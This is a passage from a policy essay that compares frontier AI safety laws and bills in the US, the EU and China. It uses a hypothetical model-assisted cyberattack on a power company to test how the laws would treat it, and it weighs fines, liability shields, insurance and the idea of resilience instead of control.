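| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | Over $100 million of computing power and $500 million a year in revenue | Be able to stop the system | Department of Homeland Security | $20 million a day |
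| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | None; a listed trait is enough | Any system with the trait | Do not build, possess, fund or deploy it | New federal department | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. They differ in which models and harms they cover. CSIS says the texts are similar because the same few companies, academics and campaign groups worked on many of them. Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and helped lead the group that drafted the EU Code's transparency rules.

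### A $700 million cyberattack

Suppose a criminal gang asks a frontier model how to break into the control systems of a regional power company. The model gives precise instructions, and the gang follows them, causing $700 million in damage without hurting anyone. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations and $200 million of computing power, and its developer has annual revenue of $20 billion. Of the regimes that define harm by its results, only SB 1047 and the EU AI Act clearly cover this attack.

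SB 1047 would have treated the gang's attack on the power company as a critical harm because the damage exceeds $500 million, the target is critical infrastructure and the instructions were precise. An attack on a fashion retailer would probably not have qualified in the same way, because the California Legislature defined critical infrastructure as assets whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. The Attorney General would have had to rely on the clause about other grave harms of comparable severity. Even in the power company's case, the state could not have proved a violation without showing that the developer had failed in a duty, such as reasonable care.

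The attack falls outside the definition in California, New York and Illinois because it caused less than $1 billion in damage and because the gang directed it. The definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Either reason alone would exclude the attack, so it would still not qualify if it had caused $1.2 billion in damage.

These state laws would still bind the developer in some ways. They address the risk of a disaster, so a $700 million attack could be good evidence that the model might cause a larger one. The Attorney General could also fine the developer for breaking its own framework, whatever the damage. But the developer would probably not have to report the attack.

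The FRONTIER Act's list of weapons includes cyber weapons, which probably removes the problem of human direction, but the bill keeps the $1 billion threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act has a threshold of $100 million but requires unintended conduct, and it is doubtful that a model that did what a criminal asked meets that requirement. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the damage is irrelevant because a model that can hack its way past restrictions arguably has a banned trait.

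The EU AI Act has no minimum sum. Before release, signatories to its Code must assess the risk of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so the AI Office could ask why the safeguards had failed. The developer would have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of the power supply. If power returned quickly, or the target was a retailer, the duty to report would depend on the Commission's guidelines on cybersecurity breaches. Those guidelines do not clearly cover an attack that a model only helped with.

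### China's graded scale

Chinese emergency guidelines for generative AI use four levels of severity instead of one threshold. A national standards committee issued them in September 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and cover cyberattacks generated by AI, so the $700 million attack would have a severity level even if it fell short of the highest one.

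Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this definition consistent with the top level of China's disaster relief plan and with SB 53. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security risks alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent.

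A graded scale suits incident reporting because officials can learn about small events without treating each one as a catastrophe. The EU's staggered deadlines and SB 53's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury have a similar effect. But the Chinese guidelines are not binding. Zhang and colleagues add that China's rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks.

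### Whether regulators know enough

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough sceptical account of enforcement. In AI research, the "alignment problem" is that a system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. Guha and colleagues argue that regulation can go wrong in a similar way, when a rule does not reduce the harm that prompted it or when it sacrifices one goal for another. They examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically feasible and whether a government could run them.

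Several of its warnings have proved accurate. It cautioned that disclosure works only if an agency can verify what it receives, and SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to do so. It also warned that the criteria for registration might not track risk, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 threshold.

Guha and colleagues argue that regulators cannot easily set a licensing standard for a product with no particular task. A crash test imitates common road accidents, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes training it. This objection is strong against licensing AI for safety in general, but weaker against laws on severe risk, which cover a few named dangers. A tester can measure whether a model helps with biological weapons without knowing what most customers will do with it, although such tests have reliability problems.

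The article also describes a severe shortage of AI experts in government, but its example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows that agencies can build expertise over time. The FDA approved its first medical device with AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute now has enough expertise to design a test network that challenges the best models. But expertise and legal power often belong to different bodies. The British institute tests models with developers' consent, while California can sue developers but has no comparable team of testers. The EU has combined the two, but with a small staff.

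A new agency could combine them in the United States. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose one to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that the federal government keeps stretching laws written for other purposes, such as export controls, and that each improvised fix makes the next one harder. Guha and colleagues advise against a single AI regulator because at least eight federal agencies already have AI-related powers, and a new body would lack their knowledge of fields such as employment and medical devices. That is a good reason not to give one agency every kind of AI, but it is a weaker argument against a small office for catastrophic risks from frontier models, since no existing agency has that as its main job.

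### Rules that age

Approval in other industries takes much longer than the life of many AI models. Guha and colleagues cite figures showing that the FDA's median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, but about ten months for standard applications in 2018. Reviews may have become faster because the agency relied on less evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it first warned that the model might be critical. A ten-month review would have changed the whole industry's schedule. Some supporters of licensing would welcome that change, but no legislature has yet accepted it.

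Updates add to the difficulty because a developer may change a model after approval, sometimes to make it safer. The FDA has begun to let medical device makers describe limited changes in advance, so that one approval covers those changes. A regulator of frontier AI could similarly approve in advance any update that leaves a model below an agreed level of dangerous ability. The developer would still have to test each update, and the regulator would have to trust the tests.

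The cases suggest that some parts of a law go out of date much faster than others. SB 53's compute threshold stays fixed until the legislature votes to change it, while the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. A duty to report a stolen model does not depend on a figure that becomes outdated. Slow amendment is therefore a serious objection to fixed numbers in statutes, but much less so to regulation in general. But flexible rules give officials more discretion, which developers can challenge in court.

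Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has a different worry about timing. In an interview quoted in Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, he said he was "terrified" of democracies legislating in fear about something they do not understand, though he agreed that AI needs regulation. His concern applies better to the ban on "precursor" traits than to disclosure duties, which help legislators understand what they are regulating.

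### What a fine costs a $20 billion company

The developer in the example has revenue of about $2.3 million an hour. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation equals 26 minutes' revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost the developer $20 million, or just under nine hours' revenue. The EU's 3% ceiling comes to $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

Whether a fine deters a violation depends on how much the company gains and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a company can make an extra $50 million by skipping two weeks of safety tests that its framework promises, and has a 50% chance of being caught. The fine must exceed $100 million to make the violation unprofitable. A single SB 53 fine would reduce the expected gain by only $500,000. The FRONTIER Act's usual maximum of $1 million a day would reduce it by $7 million over the two weeks. The bill's highest rate of $10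 million a day would reduce it by $70 million, which would be enough. The EU's maximum would be more than enough.

A company may fear a lawsuit's publicity or the loss of customers more than a fine, and prison terms affect executives in a way that corporate fines do not. A shutdown is the strongest sanction in the cases so far. If the example model brought in half its developer's revenue, an 18-day suspension, the length of the June export controls on Anthropic, would cost about $490 million. This suggests state laws are weak deterrents mainly because they give officials no power over releases. But that power can do great damage if officials use it wrongly. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, consider restrictions a president imposes this way less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes.

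### Who writes the rules

Companies can ask for demanding rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or press legislators to weaken the rules for everyone. Guha and colleagues worry especially that licensing could make it expensive to enter the market. They point to medicines, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion, and note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023.

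So far, the cases mostly show companies weakening rules. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while the ones that passed resemble what developers were already doing. New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation after strong opposition. Most duties in the state laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so the laws have done little to keep start-ups out.

Companies know which tests are practical, so a rule they influence can still be useful. The danger is greater when they also control later changes to it. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Such a body could pay experts better than a government can. But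 FINRA answers to a federal regulator, and an AI version without one would leave developers to supervise themselves.

### Developers in other countries

A California fine has little effect on a developer with no staff or assets in the United States. Guha and colleagues compare AI licensing with export controls on software, where governments found code so hard to track that they began controlling hardware instead. Chip companies then altered their products to stay within the rules. Models that anyone can download are even harder to keep out of the country.

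Of the cases compared, the EU deals best with foreign developers, because it regulates access to a large market wherever the developer is based. This works for companies that want European customers, but it does nothing to stop criminals from running a foreign model on their own computers.

China also regulates its AI developers. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies offering generative AI services able to influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This is closer to licensing than anything in American state law, but the assessment focuses on issues such as political content and discrimination. For catastrophic risks, China relies mainly on voluntary commitments. In one survey, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Three of the twenty companies that have now signed the Seoul commitments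 are Chinese, and none of the three has published the safety framework that signatories promised. Some Western companies have also broken this promise, since eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework.

Foreign competition limits what one country's rules can achieve, but those rules can still help. As long as the most capable models come from American companies, American rules can delay the most dangerous abilities and give others time to prepare. That benefit shrinks as foreign developers catch up.

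### Few developers and familiar methods

Supporters of regulation can reply that a regulator would have only a few companies to watch. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Guha and colleagues, like Kumar and Manning, expect such numbers to grow, but the number of companies at the frontier can grow more slowly. A regulator that supervised a dozen companies the way bank supervisors oversee banks could examine how each one tests and secures all its models, though it would still miss a newcomer with one cheap and dangerous model.

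Aviation, finance and medicine offer methods to copy. Guha and colleagues, despite their scepticism, recommend two. The first is reporting harmful events, which aviation and drug regulators already use and which requires little technical capacity from the state. The second is a public body that oversees auditors, like the one the United States has for the accounting firms that audit public companies. These methods transfer well because they concern how people report and check. Safety standards are harder to copy because nobody has decades of accident data for frontier models.

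The usefulness of incident reporting also depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. California adopted incident reporting, but its officials then concluded that the law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. A reporting system that costs little to run can still miss the incidents regulators would learn the most from.

Another argument that enforcement can work is that duties can tighten as evidence arrives. For example, a rule can require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls an "if-then commitment". Zhang and colleagues point out that people who disagree about when danger will come can still agree on such a rule. But as its models approached the higher thresholds, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. METR's policy director warned that abandoning clear-cut thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises gradually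 and no single step triggers alarm. The EU's rules and the FRONTIER Act address this problem better than SB 53 because they let a regulator object when a company loosens its own conditions.

### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that controlling models is the right aim. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a separate, superintelligent species. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and advises governments to improve resilience and promote the spread of AI. Resilience means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents, for example by fixing software flaws, keeping backups and screening orders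 for dangerous DNA.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case against control by claiming that safety is not a property of a model. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they compare building a model that cannot be misused to building a computer that cannot be used for bad things. A defender and an attacker may make the same request for code, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

They developed the argument in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective". They therefore accept that governments may end up restricting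 models if they prepare badly, which makes their position less absolute than it first sounds.

Guha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about biological weapons. They recall a panic in 2010 that amateurs would use synthetic biology to engineer viruses, but the disaster did not come. In a 2023 exercise, chatbots gave students pointers on causing a pandemic, and Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest inspecting laboratories that make pathogens to order, which would stop attackers whether or not they used AI.

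The July breach supports part of this view. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, so a defender's own precautions mattered. In the power company example, isolated control systems and good backups might have prevented most of the $700 million loss, whichever model the gang used. Resilience also works against foreign and stolen models, which domestic law does not control.

Resilience has limits, though. The comparison with Wikipedia used models from 2023, and OpenAI now treats its best models as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Vaccines and hospital beds take time to prepare, while a new pathogen could spread in weeks. Resilience also moves the cost from the developer that creates the risk to hospitals, power companies and small businesses, many of which cannot afford good security.

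The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035. She objects that AI may still be more transformative than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic controls would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal, but a lack of controls would make matters worse if it does not.

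Control and resilience can also support each other. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected defenders before wider release, which gave them time to find and fix flaws. Most of the laws in the table are much milder than the drastic controls that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and disclosure and incident reports serve that goal. Their argument is much stronger against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act than against SB 53.

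### Liability and insurance as substitutes

A state could let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. Courts already apply negligence law to AI, and some legislators want to go further. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would make developers pay for injuries to people who had not used the model, if a human who behaved as the model did would have been negligent or acted intentionally. The developer could owe compensation even if it had been careful. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would instead let people sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings, as they can with other products.

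AI Frontiers argues that relying mainly on liability is premature, because judges without technical expertise would be setting standards while safety practices are still changing. The results could well be uneven, but courts will decide these cases anyway when people are hurt. The choice is whether they will have standards and records from a regulator to use.

A deeper problem with liability is that no company can pay for the largest catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $20 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $100 million a year but the developer's expected payment by only $10 million, so a company that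 considered only its own costs would not buy it.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. An insurer that had to cover the full $200 billion would want to see the developer's safeguards and would charge more if they were poor. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, which hardly exist for this kind of disaster. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. Insurers might refuse to sell the cover, or sell it only with a low limit. The United States requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, yet it also licenses and inspects every reactor. Insurance for frontier AI would probably also work best as an addition to regulation.

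### Illinois's proposed liability shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a 2026 bill, would have used a definition of critical harm for the opposite purpose, to limit developers' liability. It sets the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had followed the protocol before release.

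The shield would therefore block claims of ordinary negligence, the most common ground for suing a careless company. It could also make it harder for victims to win when the damage is greater. If a poorly tested model acting alone caused $700 million in damage, the victims could sue its developer for negligence. If the damage reached $1 billion, they would have to prove recklessness or intent, and might receive nothing. The power company in the earlier example could sue at any amount, because criminals directed the attack.

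A broader definition of catastrophe gives developers more to assess and disclose under SB 53, but would give them more protection under SB 3444. Legislators who copy a definition from one kind of law into another could therefore get the opposite of what they wanted.

Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported SB 3444. The best argument for such a shield is that it rewards companies for publishing safety plans that no law requires. A shield could be reasonable if, for instance, an independent body first confirmed that the plan was adequate. But under SB 3444 a developer needed to provide only a "high-level summary" of tests, thresholds and safeguards, and it did not need a new protocol and report for a model if it reasonably foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

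Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which the California State Assembly lists as a sponsor of SB 53, said the Illinois bill was unlikely to pass. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes him as saying that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The bill's exemption was conditional, so fewer people might have opposed it if the poll had explained the conditions.

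The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the day of its last deadline. Six weeks later, Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Reviving SB 3444 unchanged would therefore give those developers immunity largely for doing what they already have to do.
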